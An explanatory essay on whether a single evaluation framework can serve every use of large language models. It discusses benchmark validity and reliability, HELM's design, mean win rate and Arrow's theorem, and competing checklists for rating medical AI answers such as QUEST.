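# Can One Evaluation Framework Serve Every Use of Large Language Models?

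## What an evaluation framework contains and what a universal one would require

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate new text. The same model can answer a medical question, draft a contract and explain algebra. An evaluation framework is a set of rules for testing these models. The rules may specify the tasks, the qualities to judge, the scoring, the procedure or how to report results, but a framework need not specify all of these.

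*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that gathers published test results in one place, covers 2,273 benchmarks, whose results came in 31 reporting formats. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model earns credit for each final answer that matches the correct one. The field has many benchmarks but no agreed way to decide from their scores whether a model is good enough for a particular job. Some people want a single framework that would do this for every job, and others think the idea is a mistake.

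### From intended use to decision

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance written by a network of nine governments and the European Union, starts with a model's intended use because this shapes the choice of benchmark, the scoring and the report. The intended use is the job, the user and the setting for which someone is judging the model. For example, a school might want a model to help twelve-year-olds with their mathematics homework.

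The next component is the construct, the quality that the test is meant to measure. For the school, it might be mathematical reasoning. Testers can't measure reasoning directly, as they can a person's height, so they have to define it and then find something observable to stand in for it. They often skip the definition. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) argues that machine-learning researchers seem to jump from a vague idea straight to a test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced LLM benchmarks and found a somewhat better picture, with 78.2% defining what they measured. But nearly half of those definitions were contested, as in the case of harmlessness. The school also has to decide whether it wants a model that can solve the homework or one that can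 explain it to a child. Those are two constructs, and a model could be strong on one and weak on the other.

The test items are the questions or problems. They are always a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and a skewed sample gives a skewed result. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows its questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The competition's problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

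Scoring turns each answer into a number or a verdict. The most common method is exact matching, which 81.3% of the reviewed benchmarks used at least in part. It counts an answer as right only if it is the same as the correct one. GSM8K works this way. For the school, this means a model could give a muddled explanation, arrive at 42, and get full marks.

An aggregate score then combines the results from many items into one number, which can vary widely with the rule for combining them. If a model has a one-in-four chance of solving each problem and makes four independent attempts at every problem, its average score is 25%. Its expected score is about 68% if one success in four attempts is enough for credit, and about 5% if it needs at least three. Giving credit for a single success might suit a programmer who can run every attempt and keep the one that works, but not a child who sees only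 one answer and has no way to check it. NAAIMES similarly distinguishes averages, which describe typical performance, from worst-case figures, which are more useful for assessing risk.

The last part of a framework is the decision about what score is high enough. Testing specialists call that point a cut score. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines it as a point on the scale above which people report, interpret or act on scores differently. General guidance often omits this step, and NAAIMES places the interpretation of results outside its scope. The school must decide whether 90% is enough, and the answer depends on what happens to the child who gets one of the other 10%.

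### Scoring answers that have no single correct wording

Exact matching fails when the answer is a paragraph. Testers then have three main tools. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) used all three to evaluate summaries of patients' records.

A reference answer is an answer that somebody wrote or approved in advance, and a scorer compares the model's answer with it. In one task, the model had to list a patient's active medical problems, and the reference answer was a list of the problems that medical experts had marked in the doctor's note.

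A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached. Their rubric has nine, including whether the summary is accurate, thorough and succinct. Scorers rate eight of them from 1 to 5 and mark the ninth, on stigmatizing language, yes or no.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answers. Croxford and colleagues gave the judge the same original notes, summary and rubric that their physicians had received. The appeal is speed, since the best judge took 22 seconds per summary and the physicians took about ten minutes. But a judge may make errors that nobody notices, so NAAIMES tells evaluators to check its scores against human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that once testers decide to automate the scoring, they are under pressure to measure whatever a machine can score, which may not be what they set out to measure.

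### Validity and reliability

Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score for a given use. By NCME's definition, a test whose scores serve several uses needs separate evidence for each. For example, a model's 95% on GSM8K is decent evidence that it can solve school word problems, but poor evidence that it can find the mistake in a child's working. A framework that used one test for every purpose would therefore still need evidence that the test was valid for each purpose. Many benchmarks lack such evidence for even one use. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

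Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. If one doctor gives a summary 5 out of 5 and another gives it 2, the score depends on who happened to read it. A test can be reliable without being valid. A program that compares two numbers will return the same verdict every time, and that has no bearing on whether the numbers were worth comparing. (Usage varies. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, use "reliability" for something closer to trustworthiness, a bundle of qualities that includes accuracy and safety.)

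The usual measure of agreement between raters in the medical studies is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, start from a simple ratio:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Variance measures how spread out numbers are. If doctors are rating summaries, the true variance comes from real differences in quality between the summaries, and the error variance comes from everything else, including the doctors' disagreements. In a made-up example of spine measurements, Koo and Li have a true variance of 9.6 and an error variance of 12.8, which gives an ICC of 9.6 / 22.4, or 0.43. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Their rule of thumb is that anything below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and anything higher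 is excellent. By that rule, the best LLM judge in the study by Croxford and colleagues had good agreement with the physicians, with an ICC of 0.818.

The ICC has ten forms, which can give different values on the same data. If one doctor always scores exactly a point below another, the forms that measure consistency treat the pair as in perfect agreement, while the forms that measure absolute agreement do not. The ICC can also be low even when the doctors hardly ever differ by more than a point, if the summaries are all about equally good and there is little true variance to detect. Koo and Li say that no standard value for acceptable reliability exists, which makes it hard to write one into a universal framework.

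### Five things "universal" can mean

People who call for a universal framework may want everyone to use the same test items, list of qualities to judge, measurement scale, procedure for building a test, or format for reporting results. These goals require very different amounts of agreement.

In the most literal version of a universal framework, every model takes the same test and anyone can compare the scores. HELM, a large benchmark suite for language models, is an attempt of roughly this kind. For the scores to establish whether a model suits a given job, the test would have to include a fair sample of that job and every other job, or there would have to be good evidence that success on the test carries over. Most existing test items don't closely resemble anyone's job. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Even when a test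 is realistic, its results may not hold in other settings. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a model from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It is not a language model, but it illustrates the problem. When outsiders tested it on other patients, it scored 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, far below the advertised figure.

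A shared list of qualities would require less, because testers in law and medicine could write their own questions and still agree to judge every answer for, say, accuracy and clarity. *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) proposes such a list for all uses of language models, under the four headings of performance, interaction, operations and governance. But testers can use the same word for different tests, and a model could pass one and fail the other. Yang, Ko and Woo reduced the criteria in 71 health care studies to six qualities, including consistency. Studies of tools for clinicians tended to check whether an answer contradicted itself, while studies of tools for the public more often checked whether the model gave the same answer when asked again.

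What about a shared scale? Here the tests may differ but the results come out in the same units, so that a 60 in law and a 60 in medicine mean the same level of ability. Marking everything from 1 to 5 does not achieve this, any more than two schools agree on what an A is because both hand out As. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out what would help to justify pooling several tests into one measure. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and they should do so more than scores on tests of different abilities. The simplest statistical model of this treats each score as

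score = weight × ability + error

where the ability belongs to the model under test, and the weight and the error belong to the particular test. If one ability accounts for most of the pattern in the scores, a common scale has something to measure. If it does not, the common number is an average of unlike things.

Evaluators can agree on a procedure without agreeing on what to test. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) propose that any evaluation can be described as measuring some amount of some concept in instances from a population. One of their examples is a tutoring system's average performance on questions from a Korean university entrance exam. Another is how often a search assistant produces stereotypes in its answers to users in the United States. These tests measure different qualities in different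 units and share no items, but both require the tester to define the amount, concept, instances and population, then justify the steps from definition to measurement. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, is similarly general. It is meant for every sector and prescribes no particular tests. A hospital could not decide whether to buy a model from such a general procedure alone. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not help users choose which measurements to make or what decisions should follow from them.

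A common reporting format is the most modest of the five. Evaluators test as they please but record the same facts about each test, such as the exact version of the benchmark, the model's settings and who ran it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) shows why these details matter. It traces the headline "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to a score that one outside organization reported for the advanced part of a particular 500-problem version of the benchmark. A good format lets readers discover that two scores are not comparable, but it does not make them comparable.

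A framework can be universal in one of these ways and local in another. In school-leaving exams, for example, everyone answers the same questions, but each university sets its own cut score. A framework could also combine local questions with a common procedure. Much of the argument over universal frameworks fails to distinguish these possibilities. Bielick and colleagues reject the idea that general-purpose models deserve general-purpose evaluations, but they also blame the present confusion on a lack of shared principles. They offer five principles for all AI in health care, two of which are that testing should be local and that it should be specific to the task. Yang and colleagues doubt that a single universal standard could be adequate, but they ask for standardized frameworks, with common definitions and procedures, fitted to each domain. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions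 of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of health care communication, says that the lack of a unified framework makes studies hard to compare. One could accept all three positions by sharing the procedure and the definitions and leaving the test items to each domain.

The disagreement is partly factual, because only evidence can settle whether a score on shared items, or on a shared scale, predicts how well a model will do a particular job. Uniformity also doesn't guarantee a sound comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues, for tests that try to provoke harmful output, that using the same measurement procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement.

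### One model, one chart, two jobs

Medicine is the hardest case for a universal framework because summarising a patient's history and suggesting possible diagnoses can look almost identical. The 2026 review *Large language models in healthcare* points out that language models can do either with little retraining. A hospital might well use one model for both, on the same patient's chart.

The same statement about a patient can be right for one task and wrong for another. A chart might record chest pain, a normal heart tracing and a long flight the week before, with no mention by any doctor of a blood clot in the lung. If the hospital asks a model for possible diagnoses, a clot should probably be on the list, and omitting it could be a serious failure. But if the hospital asks for a summary and the model writes that the patient has a clot, it has invented a finding that the next doctor may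 treat as established.

Accuracy matters for both summarising a patient's record and diagnosing the patient, but a summary is accurate if it matches the record, while a diagnosis is accurate if it matches what is actually wrong with the patient, which the record may not contain. The reference answers therefore come from different places. An expert can check a summary against the chart right away, but finding the right diagnosis may need a scan that nobody has ordered yet. A rubric that gives credit for going beyond the recorded evidence will raise the scores of good diagnoses and bad summaries, and one that penalises it will lower them.

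## HELM, the attempt at one suite for all language models

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticized the idea of a single test for every model a year before a group at Stanford tried it. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, they argued that no finite set of tasks can represent general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum said to hold everything in the whole wide world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

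Their two main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that many researchers treated as a test of general language understanding. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and cut the list mostly on practical grounds such as licensing and awkward formats. No theory of language understanding guided the choice, so a high score shows little more than that a model does well on those tasks. ImageNet's creators hoped to map the entire world of objects, but 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

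Raji and colleagues also objected to averaging. They quoted the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99%. Both are percentages, but their average has no clear meaning.

A finite test could still be a fair sample of the jobs people give to language models, but nobody has a list of those jobs to draw it from. Raji and colleagues wanted benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, to study broader abilities, instead of adding more tests to general benchmarks.

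### Sixteen scenarios and seven metrics

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) introduced HELM, a broad suite of tests. They hoped it would help establish a common standard for testing language models.

They began with a map of what one could test. In their terms, a scenario combines a task, a domain and a language, for example summarising news articles in English. A metric is a quality to measure. Together the two form a grid, with a row for each scenario and a column for each metric. Liang and colleagues chose 16 core scenarios and seven metrics:

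- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time
- robustness, or how well its accuracy survives typos and similar changes
- fairness, for example how well its accuracy survives a change of dialect
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

That makes 112 cells, of which they filled 98. Another 26 scenarios examined particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation.

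The extra columns mattered. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate at answering questions about stories, with 72.6%, but this fell to 38.9% when the testers made small changes to the input.

Starting from a map also made the gaps visible, which partly answers Raji and colleagues. Liang and colleagues said that HELM did not cover clinical, financial, educational or customer-service text. A school that wanted a homework tutor or a hospital that wanted a summariser would have found nothing in HELM designed for that use.

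HELM's clearest achievement was to test models on the same scenarios. Before it, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios. The papers that introduced two major models, Google's T5 and one from Anthropic, had no datasets in common. Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations and raised the average to 96.0%. This took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. The results are valuable even if the 16 core scenarios don't represent every use of language models.

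It is less clear how much the overall results help someone choose a model for a particular task. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first across the core scenarios for accuracy, robustness and fairness. But on one part of one scenario, deciding which studies belong in a systematic review, it scored 40.8%, while several models that ranked below it overall scored 97.5%. Liang and colleagues advised practitioners to choose the scenarios and metrics that fit their own use before reading the results, which leaves the hardest part of the decision to the user.

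### The same prompt for every model

A model's score depends heavily on how testers present the question. HELM gave every model the same instructions and usually five solved examples, followed by the question. On an anatomy test, for instance, the prompt would contain multiple-choice questions with their answers filled in, then one with the answer left blank. The testers repeated each experiment three times with different examples, because the choice of examples also affects the score.

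Liang and colleagues found that the best way to prompt varied from one model to another, so using the same method for every model would favour some over others. Meta's model OPT, for example, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, when the testers presented each continuation in a separate prompt without solved examples. When they listed the options together and included five solved examples, it scored 30.2%, little better than guessing. HELM's scores therefore measure how well a model performs when prompted in one particular way.

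The problem persists in models newer than those of 2022. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven openly available models on four benchmarks with three styles of prompt, and found that changing the style changed the order of the models. A common procedure also gives every model any errors in the test, and Manik and Wang found one in their own materials. In their first version of one benchmark, the correct answer was option A in all 500 questions, so a program that always chose A would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the options, it would have scored 23.8%.

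### Mean win rate and its weakness

HELM produces a table of scores for each model, and Liang and colleagues thought a simple ranking would hide the trade-offs. But people want to know which model is best, and *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes how HELM also had an overall ranking that combined results from all 16 core scenarios.

HELM ranked models by their mean win rate. A model's win rate against one rival is the share of tasks on which it scores higher, and the mean win rate is the average of these shares over all rivals. This method is attractive because nobody has to decide how many points of accuracy in answering questions are worth one point of quality in summaries. With a plain average of scores, the tasks on which scores vary most can determine the ranking.

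Its weakness shows up in a small example. Suppose that models A and B take five tasks and A wins three of them. A's mean win rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.40. Then someone enters a third model, C, and the results look like this:

| Tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

A beats C on three of the five tasks, so its mean win rate stays at 0.60. B beats C on all five, so its mean win rate rises to (0.40 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.70. C scores 0.20. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B on three of the five tasks.

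C's entry tells a buyer choosing between A and B nothing new about how either performs on the five tasks, yet without C, A would have been on top. One could still defend the new order by pointing out that A sometimes loses to a weak model and B never does.

This also happens with real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For each subject, they ordered the models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and brevity, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. In high-school world history, they started with 15 models and added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They could produce such flips in 44 of the 57 subjects.

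### Arrow's theorem and the cost of variety

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, traced the problem to a famous result about voting. If each task is a voter and each model a candidate, then a leaderboard is an election. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Translated to benchmarks, they are:

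- No single task dictates the result.
- If every task puts one model above another, the final ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, and not on which other models took part.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings, with at least three models.

The mean win rate breaks the third condition, and other rules have different problems. One alternative is to rank A above B whenever A wins on most of the measures. This would have kept A ahead in the example, but majority results can form a cycle, and then no ranking can agree with all of them. In HELM's results for formal logic, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

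Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable particular leaderboards are, which can't be worked out from Arrow's theorem alone. They studied eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate, three of them built from HELM's data. For each they computed a diversity score, which is 0 if all the tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings disagree as much as random ones would. They then took the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for the set whose addition would most change the order of that top fifth. In more than half of the benchmarks, they could move at least one leading model by half the length of the list or more, which is six places in a list of thirteen.

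They ran a similar experiment on seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks. This time they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This pulls every model's score on the task towards chance but should not change how the models rank on it, so it effectively gives the task less weight in the average. The worst disturbance they found reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks range from common sense to mathematics, and 12% on SuperGLUE, whose tasks are more alike.

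In both kinds of benchmark, the more diverse ones were less stable. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. When Zhang and Hardt measured instability by the largest move of any one model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.50. This is awkward for anyone who wants a universal suite, because such a suite is meant to be diverse.

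These figures are worst cases, however. Zhang and Hardt looked for the most disruptive additions, and companies do not release models to disrupt a leaderboard. In the second experiment they could randomise almost all of a task's answers, which is almost the same as deleting the task. When they kept at least half of the answers intact, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% to 13%, which is still a lot for a change that should not matter. They also had to estimate missing scores in some of the HELM data. A correlation across eighteen benchmarks does not prove that every diverse suite must be unstable.

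Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues question whether Arrow's fourth condition fits benchmarks. Real measures do not produce every possible combination of rankings, because models tend to trade one quality against another in regular ways. If the models can be lined up so that each measure has a single best point and results get steadily worse on either side of it, majority voting gives a consistent order. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that they tried (about 41%), HELM's MMLU results had this structure in every subject. A stable ranking is therefore sometimes possible, but one cannot count on it.

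Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use only rankings. A team can still publish every score separately, average scores with weights chosen for a particular job, or set a minimum score. If a hospital requires 95% on a certain test, whether a model passes does not depend on how many other models take the test.

The mean win rate is also harder to rig than a plain average. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of the MMLU subjects in HELM a developer would have to cheat on, by training a model on the test questions, to take first place. The median model would need to cheat on 44.5 of the 57 subjects under the mean win rate, but only 16 under a plain average. Perfect scores on a few subjects can raise a model's average a lot, but each subject adds at most one win against each rival, however high the score.

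### What became of HELM

Later versions of the general suite were much smaller. HELM Lite, released in December 2023, had ten scenarios. It dropped the calibration, robustness and fairness tests to save money, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*. Two of the ten scenarios tested professional knowledge. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) lists them as MedQA for medicine and LegalBench for law, a field the original HELM had already covered to some extent. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, so it involves no patient charts or summaries.

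HELM Capabilities followed in March 2025 with five scenarios, one each for general knowledge, scientific reasoning, following instructions, dialogue and mathematics. A separate suite, HELM Safety, had covered risks since 2024. The original HELM reported accuracy, bias and toxicity side by side so that readers could see the trade-offs between them. Readers now had to consult two leaderboards to make that comparison.

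Meanwhile, the Stanford group and its partners built suites for other kinds of models and uses. HEIM covers models that generate images, VHELM covers models that interpret them, and AHELM covers models that work with audio. MedHELM covers medical tasks, and there are leaderboards for Arabic, Chinese, Thai and the languages of Southeast Asia. These suites also change what is measured. HEIM, for instance, measures twelve qualities instead of HELM's seven, including originality and aesthetics, which are not relevant to a summary of a patient's record.

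Even adapting HELM to another language changed the procedure. For *HELM Arabic* (2025), Stanford CRFM worked with Arabic.AI, a company whose own model came first in the results. The team chose seven Arabic benchmarks, including school exams from North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf. They labelled the multiple-choice options with Arabic letters and gave the models no solved examples. They also switched off the extended reasoning that some models do before answering, and left out any model that could not work without it. These choices are sensible, but they make the results hard to compare with those of the original HELM, where models usually saw five examples. HELM Arabic also ranks models by mean score instead of mean win rate. A model's mean score does not change when another model is added, so the reversal between A and B could not happen there. However, according to figures from Gordienko,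 Schollmeyer and colleagues, a ranking by mean score is easier to rig.

Liang and colleagues called HELM a "living benchmark" that they would keep updating with new models and scenarios. But under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have looked after the software since June 1, 2026, and the official leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. The code and old results remain available, though parts of the code may stop working as companies withdraw models or change how programs connect to them. The policy mentions the maintainers' lack of time but no flaw in the design, so the closure is weak evidence against a universal suite. It does suggest that such a suite is hard to keep up, since every important new model requires another round of tests.

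The offshoots show that HELM succeeded as software. A team that wants to test models in Arabic can use existing code to send questions to many companies' models, score the answers and publish every prompt and response. Liang and colleagues had expected this kind of growth, and wrote in 2022 that their approach could extend to images, video and even proteins, with new maps and new benchmarks for each.

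HELM failed as a single test for all language models. The test items, the qualities measured, the prompts and the ranking rule all changed from one suite to another, usually for good reasons, so the scores no longer meant the same thing. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o has an overall result of 0.79 in *VHELM* (2024), and one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has the same result on HELM Arabic. The VHELM figure is a mean win rate, which depends on which other models were tested, while the HELM Arabic figure is an average score on seven Arabic benchmarks.

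## QUEST and the competing checklists for rating medical answers

The original HELM contained no clinical text, and medical researchers mostly designed their own tests. Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 519 of these studies, published between January 2022 and February 2024, for their JAMA review *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*.

Only 5% of the studies used data from the care of real patients. The rest relied on exam questions, cases invented by clinicians, or questions written by specialists. Nearly half (44.5%) tested medical knowledge, typically with questions from licensing exams, and 19.5% tested diagnosis. Only four studies looked at clinical note-taking and one at writing prescriptions. The task was question answering in 84.2% of the studies and summarisation in 8.9%. Almost all the studies (95.4%) measured accuracy. Far fewer measured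 fairness, bias or toxicity (15.8%), and only 1.2% checked whether the model's confidence matched how often it was right.

These percentages are rough because the reviewers sorted the studies by title and abstract, with GPT-4's help, and checked the methods sections only to settle disagreements. The studies also predate today's models, but the imbalance has lasted. *Large language models in healthcare*, whose search ran to April 2026, found that only nine of 78 studies tested a model in real clinical work.

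The choice of which qualities to rate may also affect the verdict. Bedi and colleagues contrast two studies of how well ChatGPT-4 could diagnose. One team rated relevance, correctness, helpfulness and safety, and found the answers superficial and sometimes wrong. The other rated only correctness and found the model about as accurate as clinicians. The two teams probably used different cases, so the longer list may not have caused the harsher verdict. But a reader who wants to know whether the model can diagnose can't combine the two results.

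Bedi and colleagues wanted shared definitions of the tasks and qualities being evaluated, like those HELM had supplied for language models in general. They found no existing classification in consistent use, so they wrote their own, which groups the qualities under seven headings. Several other teams have also written their own classifications.

### QUEST's 17 qualities

Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people had rated a model's medical answers. From these they built QUEST, a framework with 17 qualities under five headings:

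- **Quality of information:** accuracy, relevance, currency (whether the answer is up to date), comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement with established facts, and usefulness
- **Understanding and reasoning:** understanding the question, and logical reasoning
- **Expression style and persona:** clarity and empathy
- **Safety and harm:** bias, harm, "self-awareness" (whether the model recognises its limits), and fabrication, falsification or plagiarism
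- **Trust and confidence:** trust and satisfaction

A hospital does not have to rate all 17 qualities. Its team first writes down what the model is for, what it will do, whom it will affect and what would count as success, then picks the ones that fit. For a chatbot that talks to patients, clarity and empathy may matter most.

Tam and colleagues stress that each use of a model needs its own plan. If one model summarises notes in the emergency department and also answers patients' questions in primary care, the hospital needs two plans, each with its own goals, raters and qualities to assess. QUEST provides the same vocabulary and procedure for every use, but it supplies no test questions or pass mark.

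### Choosing and training the raters

The raters should resemble the people who will use the model. Tam and colleagues recommend six raters for clinical uses and four for education or research. The raters learn what each point on the scale means from a written guide, then practice on a small batch of answers. In one worked example, they get two hours of training and start by rating ten summaries alongside the original records. They discuss their disagreements, the team revises the guide, and they repeat the exercise until they agree well enough.

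The suggested threshold is a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors read the same 100 answers, and each marks 90 as safe and 10 as unsafe. If they assigned those marks at random, they would agree on about 82 answers. If they agree on 90, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. To reach 0.7, they would have to agree on about 95. The correction is useful in medicine because most answers may be fine, and two careless raters could agree most of the time by approving everything.

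If the raters repeat the exercise until they agree, their discussions can clear up vague instructions. But the discussions can also teach everyone to rate as the most senior doctor does, which would make the ratings reliable but no more valid.

### Sample size and statistical tests

Tam and colleagues recommend evaluating at least 130 answers for clinical decision support and 100 for uses such as education. The median decision-support study they found had only two raters and 22 answers, even though errors in decision support can directly harm patients.

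But the recommended numbers are the 75th percentile of what earlier studies used, not the result of calculating how many answers it takes to catch a dangerous error. A hospital could follow the advice on sample size and still have a fair chance of missing such an error. If a model makes one in 1% of its answers, the chance that a sample of 130 contains none is 0.99^130, or about 27%. With 22 answers, it is about 80%.

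QUEST also includes a decision tree for choosing a statistical test. To compare the ratings of two models, a team uses a t-test if the ratings roughly follow a bell curve and a Mann–Whitney test, which works on ranks, if they don't. For three or more models, the equivalent tests are ANOVA and the Kruskal–Wallis test. For categories such as "harmful" and "not harmful", the team uses a chi-square test, or Fisher's exact test if the sample is small. These tests help to show whether a difference between models is larger than chance would easily explain, but not whether the better model is good enough.

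Tam and colleagues also want raters not to know whether a person or a model wrote each answer. Only 41 of the 142 studies reported hiding this, and 80 did not report whether they did.

### How researchers have used QUEST

Tam and colleagues illustrate QUEST with two imagined projects in an emergency department. In the first, a model summarises notes, and raters check each summary against the original notes, putting accuracy and comprehensiveness first. In the second, a model decides how urgently patients need care, and separate experts judge every case without seeing the model's answer. Their decisions become the standard. The examples show that the same procedure can accommodate two very different tasks, but they aren't evidence that it works, since nobody carried them out. The summary project also departs from the guidance by requiring at least seven raters instead of six.

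In a preprint of the same paper, Tam and colleagues describe QUEST as a starting point and expect its use to vary between specialties and institutions. Its use has varied in later studies. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of stress injuries to bone, five experts rated answers on seven qualities chosen from QUEST. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, a study of weight-loss surgery, describes its design as closely aligned with QUEST, but its raters mainly scored accuracy. They did not rate style, and they considered safety only where a wrong answer might be unsafe. Although both studies cite QUEST, a surgeon could not use them to compare how safe the models' answers were.

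### Three rivals

Hua, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation*, found 11 existing frameworks for medical chatbots. They pooled the frameworks' questions and arranged 271 of them in a new one, HAICEF. Many of the questions concern the whole product, including its privacy policy and security, not just its answers. HAICEF is divided so finely that four of its 60 lowest-level categories have no questions.

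Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Clinical Nursing*, reviewed 42 studies and extracted 37 measures. With help from eight experts, they sorted these into six groups: performance and accuracy, clinical validity and safety, workflow, user experience, reliability and ethics, and the development of nurses' skills.

*Large language models in healthcare* proposes a governance framework with five dimensions: technical performance, clinical validity, equity, workflow and governance. It rates administrative drafting as low risk, clinical drafts that a person must approve as moderate risk, and systems that influence diagnosis or treatment as high risk. The same model could therefore need much stricter testing for one use than for another.

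The table compares some of what the four frameworks cover.

| Quality | QUEST | HAICEF | Nursing framework | Governance framework | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Answer is factually correct | Results are precise and correct | Accuracy against a known answer, plus experts' judgement of the facts | Correctness on the specific task | Close match |
| Workflow | Not covered | Fit with existing processes | Response time and efficiency | Time saved after checking, and effort for staff | Three broadly match |
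| Bias | Prejudice in an answer | Bias in data, design, institutions and people | Fairness and bias of the model | Differences in results between groups of patients | Same name, different tests |
| Safety | Harmful content in an answer | Harm control, origin of data, and users' over-reliance | One group with factuality, completeness and relevance | Clinically serious errors, such as omitted warnings | Same name, different scope |
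| Reliability or consistency | Same quality of answer to similar questions | Few failures, reproducible results, monitoring and fit with workflow | Stability, but also bias and explainability | Same results in repeated runs | Similar names, different scope |
| Found in only one | Plagiarism | Security against intruders | Growth in nurses' skills | How often clinicians override the model | No match |

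The row on reliability shows why comparing headings can mislead. A model that gave the same prejudiced answer every time would do well on consistency in QUEST. In the nursing framework, reliability covers both stability and bias, so the model would do well on the first and badly on the second. A hospital that read only the headings might think two reports on the model conflicted when they had measured different things.

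Specialists can also make mistakes when comparing these frameworks. *Large language models in healthcare* compares existing frameworks to show what its new one adds. It marks QUEST as not addressing equity, although bias is one of QUEST's 17 qualities, and it misstates what the acronym stands for. It also concludes that no existing framework covers workflow, although HAICEF had listed workflow integration ten months earlier. A narrower claim about equity would be correct, because QUEST does not require testers to choose patient groups in advance and compare results between them.

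None of the four has evidence from use in a hospital. Hua and colleagues planned to test HAICEF in practice and seek wider agreement from experts. Ma and colleagues relied on three meetings of their eight experts, who came from three health care institutions and one university. They call the result preliminary and say they lacked the evidence to set priorities or weights. The governance framework is based on a review of published studies and a cross-check against other frameworks, and its requirements for moderate and high risk have not yet been tested in real settings. Expert agreement is some evidence that a list contains sensible items, but it doesn't show that a highly rated model will help patients or that two hospitals using the list would reach the same verdict.

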